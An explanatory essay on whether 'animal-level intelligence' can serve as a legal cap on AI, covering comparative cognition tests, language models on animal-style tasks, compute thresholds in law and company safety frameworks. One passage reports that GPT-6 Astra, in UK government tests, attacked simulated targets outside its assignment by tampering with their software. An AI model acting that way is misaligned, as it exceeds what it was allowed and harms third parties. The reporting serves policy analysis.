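MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on only two tasks, both described in *The comparative science of "self-control"*. In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches someone move it and has to resist searching in the old place. In the cylinder task, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the visible food and bumps into the wall. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted the scores best. MacLean and colleagues took this as evidence about the evolution of self-control.

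Other researchers doubted that the tasks measured self-control. The term usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. To reach round the cylinder, an animal only has to suppress a movement, which *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* treats as a much more basic skill. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, so if they do badly on the cylinder task, the task may be a poor measure of self-control. An animal that has never seen clear plastic might also fail because it doesn't know the wall is there.

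The link with brain size weakened when researchers tested more birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds matched great apes despite having much smaller brains, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports a high score for an even smaller bird. Brain volume had looked like a good stand-in for ability because the original sample was mostly mammals, with very few birds. A regulator who uses parameter count as a stand-in for a model's ability takes the same risk, since the next design may achieve more with fewer parameters.

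A recent reanalysis also casts doubt on the other task, the A-not-B task. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that only monkeys and apes beat chance, and that larger brains went with better scores only in that group. The calculation assumes that animals guess among three cups, so chance is 33%. If they ignore the middle cup, chance is 50%, and the non-primates seem to do worse than chance because they keep returning to the old hiding place. But the statistical test for birds used only three species, which by Macphail's standard is far too few to conclude that birds can't do the task.

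### How repeatable an animal's score is

All these studies compare groups. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) instead examines how reliable a single animal's score is. It combines 213 estimates from 44 studies of 25 species, including insects, snails, birds and people. Most of the data came directly from other researchers, who had tested the same individuals more than once but had never calculated how well the results agreed.

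Cauchoix and colleagues measured repeatability, which means nearly the same as reliability, in animals that repeated one cognitive task and in animals that took different tasks designed to measure the same ability. The average estimates were between 0.15 and 0.28. An earlier average for animal behaviour in general, including traits such as boldness, was 0.37. Good IQ tests have a reliability of 0.95 or more.

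With a reliability of 0.2, the standard error of measurement is √0.8, or 89%, of the standard deviation. On the IQ scale that would be more than 13 points, so a single test would be almost useless for telling which of two animals is cleverer. Averaging repeated tests helps, but raising the reliability to 0.95 would take about 76 tests, and the animal would be learning throughout. Hunger, stress and the time of day also change between sessions.

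Some measures are more stable over time. *Long-term repeatability of cognitive performance* describes a study that retested about 30 animals over three years. Two of four measures were significantly repeatable, as was a general score computed from several tasks. Inhibitory control, which the cylinder task is meant to test, was not significantly repeatable, although the result was in the same direction.

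Low repeatability affects a species average less than it affects an individual's score. If an experimenter tests 100 chimpanzees, the error of their average is about a tenth of the spread between individuals. The "chimpanzee level" on one task could therefore be quite precise. Whether it predicts performance on other tasks depends on whether animals have something like general intelligence.

### The general factor in animals

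Researchers have looked for a general factor by testing many individuals of one species to see whether those that do well on one task also do well on others, and by comparing species averages across tasks.

Early results within species seemed to support a general factor of intelligence. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reviews experiments in which a single factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance in mice's scores on five learning tasks. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* gives about 40% as typical and lists similar findings in primates, dogs and some birds. With only five tasks, the first factor would account for 20% even if the scores were unrelated, so the mouse results are weaker evidence than their closeness to the human figure suggests. If the mouse percentages are shares of the total variance, the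 tasks correlated at only about 0.23 to 0.29 on average.

The correlations are weaker across many studies. Poirier (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, found an average correlation of 0.185 over 555 pairs of measures (95% interval 0.087 to 0.287) and called the support for general intelligence in animals relatively weak. This average is less than half the figure for human mental tests and about a quarter of what Ilić and Gignac found for language models.

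But the low repeatability of animal scores may explain much of this. Noise limits how strongly two tests can correlate:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.2, the expected correlation between them can't exceed 0.2, even if they measure the same ability. Poirier's average of 0.185 is close to that limit. The comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses cover different experiments, but 0.185 is compatible with either a strong general factor hidden by poor measurement or a weak factor and better tests. The pigeon paper suggests that poor measurement also explains the result for song sparrows, one of the few birds in which not all tasks fitted a single factor.

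Finding a factor doesn't establish what it represents. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes its factor as only a statistical construct until someone validates it, and therefore tests whether the factor correlates with traits such as curiosity about new things. Even a validated factor might reflect skill at forming associations on tasks that people would solve with rules.

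Comparing species is harder, because an animal with good eyesight and clever hands may do better on every test, whatever its intelligence. To address this, Deaner (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, proposed choosing species with similar senses and movements, gathering every kind of problem on which they are known to differ, and checking whether some species do better across all of them. One badly designed apparatus could favour lemurs over monkeys, but a dozen unrelated ones are unlikely to. The approach seems sound for primates. It also suits comparisons between language models, because they all receive and produce text, but it does not suit comparing a model with a cat, because the two have no similar senses or movements.

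A general factor found across species also isn't evidence of one within a species. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, points out that the correlations across primate species might come from unrelated causes, and that only variation among individuals of one species can show whether a shared mechanism is at work. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* argues that the factor is a property of a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. Neither kind of factor provides a measure that can be applied to both a cat and a machine. Flaim (2020) reviewed the test batteries, found their results inconsistent, and called for the batteries to be redesigned for comparisons between species.

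### AI in a virtual animal laboratory

In 2019 a group of AI researchers and psychologists built Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory in which software could take tests modelled on animal cognition tests. The player is a ball in a walled arena 40 times its width. It has to reach green and yellow spheres, which represent food, and avoid red zones, which end the trial. The arena can contain ramps, tunnels, transparent walls and pushable blocks.

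The test collection has 300 tests in three variants each, for a total of 900 tasks across ten levels. The first level requires little more than going to the food. The eighth tests whether the player knows that food still exists when it rolls behind a wall, and the tenth requires using objects as tools. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), the main difference from ordinary AI tests is that the player's developers knew the arena and its objects but not the tests. In ordinary AI tests, the training tasks are usually identical or very similar to the test tasks.

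More than 60 teams entered the 2019 competition. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the results disappointing, because even the best systems did significantly worse than children in every category except finding food, internal modelling and judging numbers. Unlike the children, those systems had trained in the arena beforehand.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) later gave 40 of the tasks to three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared the models with 59 children aged six to ten and the ten best systems from the competition. Each model received a picture of the arena and wrote short commands, such as to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten steps. It could also write down its reasoning.

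The models passed some tasks on the first two levels and only occasional ones after that. The children did better on every level, and no model beat the competition systems on any level. Mecattaf and colleagues then added a worked example with pictures, to match the two-minute video the children had watched, and retested the models on the first three levels. The example made no notable difference overall. GPT-4o improved on two levels, while Gemini got worse on two.

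The comparison involved many of the contextual variables Macphail would have asked about. A model saw only one picture after each command, so if it turned all the way round it could miss food that lay to its side. Often it aimed almost correctly but went past the food and had to start again. The children steered continuously and could learn from one task to the next, whereas the models began each task afresh and had at most 30 commands. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks steering may have been harder than the problem itself.

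The scores are also imprecise. Each model had 12 trials per level, three on each of four tasks, so one extra success raised its score by about eight percentage points. All three models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

### Language models on rodent tests

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) rebuilt nine classic rodent experiments as small worlds drawn in text characters and tested 13 language models on them. In the radial arm maze, for example, four of eight corridors contain food, and the animal has to collect all of it without re-entering a corridor it has emptied. The instructions didn't state the goal of any task, so the models had to work it out from the rewards, as a rat would.

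| Test-taker | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| Rodents (approximate) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open model | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |
| Simple learning program | 31.2% |

These results don't show that Opus 4.7 has passed the level of a rat, because no rodent took the tests. Bugaud estimated the animal values from published learning curves, most of which recorded something else, such as the length of the path an animal swam, and he describes the values as order-of-magnitude reference points. They also depend on which animals are chosen. His figure of 70% for learning to avoid a shock comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while rats that hadn't exercised reached about 53%.

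The models' scores are also inflated, because Bugaud drew every world in three ways and counted each model's best result for each task. With the standard top-down view alone, scores fall by roughly 5 to 15 points. Three of the four models that beat the rodents would then score below them, and Opus 4.7 might too.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On the radial arm maze, the best open model solved 10% of trials, rats about 70%, and Opus 4.7 all of them. On the shock-avoidance task, most of the leading models passed only 10 to 40% of trials. The simple learning program, a form of Q-learning, passed 100%, beating both the rats and the best language models. But it scored zero on the spatial mazes and came last overall, behind random moves.

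In Bugaud's follow-up experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored from 20% to 57% as he changed only settings such as how many past moves the model could see and how many moves it had to plan at once. Four runs that appear to have used identical settings scored 31.1%, 41.5%, 45.9% and 46.7%. He warns that the runs were short and noisy, and concludes that the test measures a model together with its interface. A law capping AI systems at "rat level" would have to specify all of these settings.

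### An animal level as a legal limit

"Cat-level intelligence" could mean scoring as well as an average cat on a list of tasks, in which case the result depends on which tasks are chosen. It could also mean doing everything a cat can do. Or it could loosely compare the number of connections in a brain with the number of parameters in a model, though the ravens are a reason to distrust that comparison.

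A cap based on the first version would have the same weighting problem as any average. The second version, which bans only systems that exceed an animal at everything, would restrict very little. The language models of 2024 could write programs and explain chemistry, but they got stuck behind simulated walls that a six-year-old walks around, so the ban would not have covered them. It would also permit a system that produces new mathematics but navigates mazes poorly. If the law instead banned any system that beat the animal at even one task, it would ban Bugaud's small learning program and pocket calculators.

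Lawmakers mostly want to limit skills such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. No animal has these skills, so a scale built from animal performance does not cover them. If Macphail was right that language is what separates people from other animals, the scale also omits that distinguishing ability, which language models have from the start.

Animal tests might be more useful for robots. A rule could reasonably require machines that move among people to keep track of a child who has stepped behind a car, and comparative psychologists know how to test for that ability. But such a rule would set a minimum level of ability rather than a cap.

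### Methods worth borrowing

The methods of comparative psychology are more useful to AI testers than its rankings of species. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends checking whether an experiment rules out other explanations of a success, which protects against overrating a machine. It also recommends checking whether the experiment allows for the constraints of the system being tested, which protects against underrating it.

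In Bugaud's control conditions, random moves succeed 38% of the time, so a model that scores 50% is only 12 points above chance. He also wrote a program that only looks for a goal symbol on the map and walks to it. It scored 100% on the text version of the Morris water maze, because that version prints the platform on the map. A real mouse has to remember where the platform lies hidden under the water. A model that passes may have learned the location or may have read the symbol, and without the control program nobody could tell that the second explanation was possible.

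Testing a model on several versions of a task helps to avoid both overestimating and underestimating its ability. A model that has memorised an answer, or found a symbol that gives it away, will probably fail when the tester changes the layout, while a model that failed because of the format may succeed in another. The three variants of every Animal-AI test serve this purpose, and the cylinder task would have been more convincing with barriers of several materials.

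For a cap, testers would have to systematically vary the test conditions for every model that scored below the limit. Five harnesses, four sets of instructions and three memory settings make 60 combinations. At the price of GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3, testing one model would cost between one and three million dollars, which a company that spends billions on computing could afford but a university could not. The tester should also run a reference model known to have the ability, since a test that no model passes can't show that the new model lacks it. A regulator could address Thomas's complaint by requiring companies to publish failures along with successes.

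## Thresholds already used in law and company policy

Lawmakers have mostly avoided measuring intelligence when regulating the most advanced AI models. They set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model, and often for the developer's revenue, because both are easier to establish than ability. AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Nearly all of these thresholds trigger extra requirements rather than cap a model's capabilities, although some of the companies' thresholds become caps on paper under certain conditions.

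### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For a language model, developers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict a token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. That takes about twice as many operations, so the total is six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

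6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

This is just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would be over it.

An auditor can check the estimate against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, a run of the estimated size would take 26 days. If the company's logs record 60 days of work on the model by those chips, the developer has left something out of the estimate.

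The formula is less exact for recent designs. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted. Reinforcement learning adds computation that the formula doesn't count, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so the true figure for the example model could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

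### The European, Californian and New York rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating capability itself. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include all models with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can skip most of the measuring, however, because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after considering factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.

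The threshold can stop matching the definition over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 may have been among the best then and be mediocre now, but the presumption still applies to it. The Commission can change the threshold, but it first has to notice that it is outdated.

California first tried a broader law, SB 1047. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, the final version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of those with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, for more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, counts later training such as reinforcement learning, and puts its main duties on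 developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but the law leaves them to solve the hard problem of how to measure this.

New York's RAISE Act now uses similar thresholds. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed this ban. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

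| Rule | Training compute | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, with most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
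| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, with a similar revenue test | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

None of these thresholds is a cap, because a company may train a model with as much computation as it likes, provided it carries out the duties. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it would have to justify the order by the risks of that model, and the number of operations alone would not be enough.

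The thresholds also differ from law to law. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has extra duties in the EU, but the model does not count as a frontier model in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with international rules, warns that such differences over definitions and scope have often delayed legislation.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to Congress would use the lower threshold. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Those models would need independent safety tests, and the government could block a release that posed a catastrophic risk. The government would use computation only to determine which models to examine, and would judge a model's danger separately when deciding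 whether to block it.

### What compute can and cannot replace

Pistillo and colleagues recommend using compute as a filter to identify models for closer examination. A regulator can count operations, estimate the total before training starts, and verify it afterwards. The largest training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

Knowing the amount of training compute in advance is even more useful for a cap. By the time a finished model can be tested, someone could steal it, or it could already have caused harm inside the company. A compute limit can stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model. Perplexity can give a similar warning, but only once the run is under way, or earlier if the developer forecasts it correctly.

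The main weakness of a fixed compute cap is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed cap would therefore permit more capable models every year, and a regulator would have to keep lowering it to hold the permitted level of ability constant.

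Even among one company's models, a more capable model can use less training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning on a smaller model had become a better use of resources than a larger pretraining run. A compute cap set between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5. Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more training compute again, so the reversal was probably temporary, but a legal limit has to work during such periods too.

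Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is the same at every reasoning setting, but its ARC-AGI-3 scores differed widely between settings. A company could stay under a training cap and spend the money it saved on more computation for each answer.

### Proposals for true compute caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, proposed capping the computation used to train AI models and to run them. The appendixes to his *Keep the Future Human* give example limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a model. About 100,000 H100 chips at full speed would reach the second limit, and they would take almost four months to reach the training limit. The United States would first pause larger runs and press other countries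 to follow. An international agency would later take over, and it could lower the cap as algorithms improved or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

Aguirre's proposal also sorts AI systems into risk tiers by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4 only in generality. The government would have to approve a safety plan before anyone trained a system strong in all three. Assigning a tier involves judging a system's ability, unlike applying the outright ban at the top, which requires only a count of operations.

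Aguirre defines that count broadly to close a loophole created by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, as they often do. Suppose the larger model took 9 × 10^26 operations and the smaller one 2 × 10^26. The smaller model alone is far under the cap, but Aguirre would add the two figures, and the total of 1.1 × 10^27 exceeds it. He applies the same reasoning to any AI output in the training data, going back until a person has significantly changed the material. This could be very hard to apply to text from the web, because a strict auditor might have to add the computation of any chatbot that wrote some of the pages, and may not be able to find out which chatbot it was.

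*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much lower limit. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs somewhat below that. The model in the worked example, which narrowly avoids the EU's extra duties, would use nine times the computation this cap allows. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher and would still let companies build very strong systems, whereas the institute's would ban many existing ones. The two proposals show how little agreement there is on how much computation makes a model too dangerous to build.

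Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit how companies use their computing rather than the size of any training run. In their example, a company that uses 66% of its computing for capabilities research would have to cut this to 20% and could use most of the rest to serve customers. Each company would log the hours, user and purpose of every job on its chips. Dean and Larsen don't think ordinary logs would be reliable if companies wanted to cheat, but they argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. That estimate comes from analysis rather than a trial with a real company. Auditors would also have to agree on what counts as capabilities research. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work, but it would probably also make the model more useful.

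### OpenAI's cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement instead of a general score. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for cyber if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

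These descriptions are close to what lawmakers fear, which makes them more relevant to a ban than a benchmark average is. But terms such as "many" and "well-protected" leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing it two days later.

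A "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof, because the company takes precautions unless tests show that the model lacks the ability. This is sensible when the burden of precautions is small compared with the harm from an attack. Applied to a cap, the same rule would ban every model that could not be shown to lack the ability with available tests, and this is harder to show for better models. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, for instance, can't be used to rule out any level of hacking skill.

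Realistic simulations can provide more specific evidence. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on both what a model can do and what it tends to do when nobody asks for an attack, so they don't show how often a criminal who used the model for an attack would succeed.

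The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified adequate safeguards. This was formally a conditional cap, but it worked more like a trigger for safeguards because OpenAI decided which ones were adequate. The company released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the full abilities.

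### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and AI research

Anthropic had taken a similar precaution a year earlier. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons. In one experiment, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also used Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of error of 13 points. The model clearly helped people write better plans, but to decide whether that help crossed the threshold, Anthropic still had to judge how much a better plan contributes to a working weapon.

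The next threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judges that the model has not crossed CB-2. These conclusions can both be right, because helping experts with known weapons is different from helping them invent new ones. But a court could not tell from a score whether a model that gives the first kind of help has also crossed CB-2, and another group of specialists might put the boundary elsewhere.

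Anthropic has used even less formal evidence to judge whether its models can do AI research. Its earlier policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, and none thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. These employees know the work well, so their answers may be better evidence than a coding benchmark. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders can't repeat the survey with people who have the same experience.

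More recent figures are hard to translate into a threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models produced the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work. METR's estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's research had such a wide range that, if the law had set a limit at a doubling, it would have been unclear whether the company had exceeded it.

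Anthropic also once promised in its policy to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the February 2026 version dropped this promise for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor. A company can rewrite a voluntary cap when the cap becomes a competitive disadvantage, and better measurement would not prevent that.

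### A general score that decides when danger tests begin

A general capability score can still save testers work. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the best, uses cheap benchmarks to decide when a company must start expensive tests for dangerous abilities. The company sets thresholds somewhat below the best scores of early 2024 on several benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It also sets thresholds on cheap tests related to specific dangers, such as questions about laboratory procedures.

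The stricter regime applies once a model reaches any one of these limits, or if the developer has specially trained it on chemical or biological data. The limits on the danger-related tests are supposed to be well below the scores of human experts. On one test about biology protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%, so a company might choose a limit of 15%. Some harmless models would then go through extra tests, but banning them would be a much bigger mistake.

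Once the stricter regime applies, the company has to find tasks that a dangerous model could do and show that its own model can't do them. Before counting a failure as evidence, the testers must try fine-tuning, better instructions, tools and teams of several copies, as an attacker with the model's code might. Macphail asked for something similar from experimenters who claimed that an animal lacked an ability. The company repeats the tests every six months, and whenever a new model has used at least four times as much effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as operations.

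METR also lets a company argue, in some cases, that its model lacks a dangerous ability because the model is weaker overall than another that has already passed the tests. This argument relies on the general factor and is reasonable when comparing two ordinary chatbots. It would be risky for a model with unusual training, which is presumably why the template treats models trained on biological data separately.

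The template ends with a conditional cap, under which the company must halt further development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities. The halt lasts until it can. A general score therefore starts the process, but development stops because the model poses a specific danger and the company lacks the protections for it. A mistake in the general score would matter most if it led the company to skip the expensive tests on a dangerous model.

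### What experts thought of thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford asked specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part, though not all answered every question.

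| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should pause if its model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
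| A company should pause if it crosses a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Only AI companies should set thresholds | −1.43 |

In the survey, a red line is a level of capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, which makes it a permanent cap. The experts supported a pause at a red line more strongly than at a capability threshold, perhaps because a red line is unacceptable by definition. But they also thought existing tests were too limited to set and check capability thresholds easily, so their support for caps in principle doesn't show that they considered any particular cap workable.

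Schuett and colleagues list red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024. One is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses. Astra's simulated attacks suggest that leading models may be near or over this red line, but the red line doesn't specify how well defended the target is or how often the attack must succeed.

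The experts disagreed most about whether to use training compute to select models for closer examination. Respondents from private companies slightly opposed this (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). One possible reason is that companies would bear the cost of the examination. Another is that their staff may know more about how quickly training methods improve. Respondents were evenly balanced (an average of 0) on automatically banning any system above a risk threshold, mainly because they considered estimates of AI risk unreliable.

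The survey is two years old, so it can't reflect what respondents think after the events of 2026. None of its questions directly addressed whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they were.

### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal limit tied to capability on 30 November 2026, the day OpenAI's leaders published their two principles. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants it to slow down enough for companies to manage it safely. He outlines five elements of a law:

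1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks.
2. They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
3. They would admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people.
5. The law would pace progress at the frontier.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Authorities could also block training and internal use.

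The fifth element of Amodei's proposal would be a conditional capability cap. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the government could block the training or release of a model that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power. He gives no values for the thresholds and would let a qualified agency set them. His proposal targets ability more directly than a compute cap does, but the agency would have to solve the measurement problems that a compute cap avoids.

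The speed limit also depends on measurement, because someone has to decide whether a model is much more capable than its predecessor or only slightly more so. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next generation, and the agency could extend this period. A developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements in a row. A mistake would do less harm than under a permanent cap, because a wrongly delayed model would become available for research after a few months.

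According to Mynavi News, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger models, though it may use the model for safety work. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a long delay in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

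Critics doubt that the proposed checks would bind a company that wanted to evade them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits but can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He claims that Anthropic already has one document for California's law and another for its real decisions. Earlier in the year, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related gap in OpenAI's policy proposal, which detailed how federal law should override state laws but specified much less about how to measure models, where to put the thresholds and who would do the assessing. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its June framework that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline.

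Some lawmakers want a permanent cap. A September bill would outlaw artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to enforce the ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Greg Casar, who proposed the bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, describes its target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the target as systems that can exceed human capabilities. These descriptions would need different tests. A chess program plays better than any human and is easy to switch off, while a model that is mediocre at most things could be very hard to control if it were good at copying itself to other computers.

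## How measurement error affects a cap

Suppose lawmakers agree on an index and cap it at 150. The official test has a standard error of 2 points, the errors follow a bell curve, and the best models improve by 15 points a year. These numbers are invented, although Epoch's index rises at about that rate. A model with a true score of 151 is over the cap, but it will score below 150 whenever the test underrates it by more than one point, which happens 31% of the time.

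Suppose also that the developer may test the model five times and needs only one score below 150. The model scores 150 or higher on a single test 69% of the time. The chance that it does so on five independent tests is 0.69⁵, or 16%, so the forbidden model is cleared 84% of the time. If the regulator averaged the five scores instead, the standard error would shrink to 2/√5, or 0.9 points, and the model would be cleared 13% of the time.

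### Who bears each kind of error

Measurement error can lead a regulator to approve a model that is over the limit, and that model might then harm people. It can also lead the regulator to ban a model that is under the limit, in which case the developer loses its investment and its customers lose a useful product. Engineers call these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. With a given test, a regulator can reduce one only by increasing the other.

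To hold the chance of clearing a model truly at 150 to 5%, the regulator has to act 1.645 standard errors below the limit:

action level = 150 − 1.645 × 2 = 146.7

The table compares this rule with acting at the limit itself, and with acting only when a model is clearly over it.

| True score | Cleared if the regulator acts at 146.7 | Acts at 150 | Acts at 153.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 80% | 99% | almost 100% |
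| 147 | 44% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 149 | 13% | 69% | 98% |
| 151 | 2% | 31% | 87% |
| 153 | under 1% | 7% | 56% |

The guard band is the 3.3 points between 146.7 and 150, or about 80 days of progress at 15 points a year. A cautious developer would lose more than that, because a model whose true score is 146.7 has only an even chance of clearance. To be 95% sure of clearance, the developer has to aim for 143.4, about 160 days of progress below the limit.

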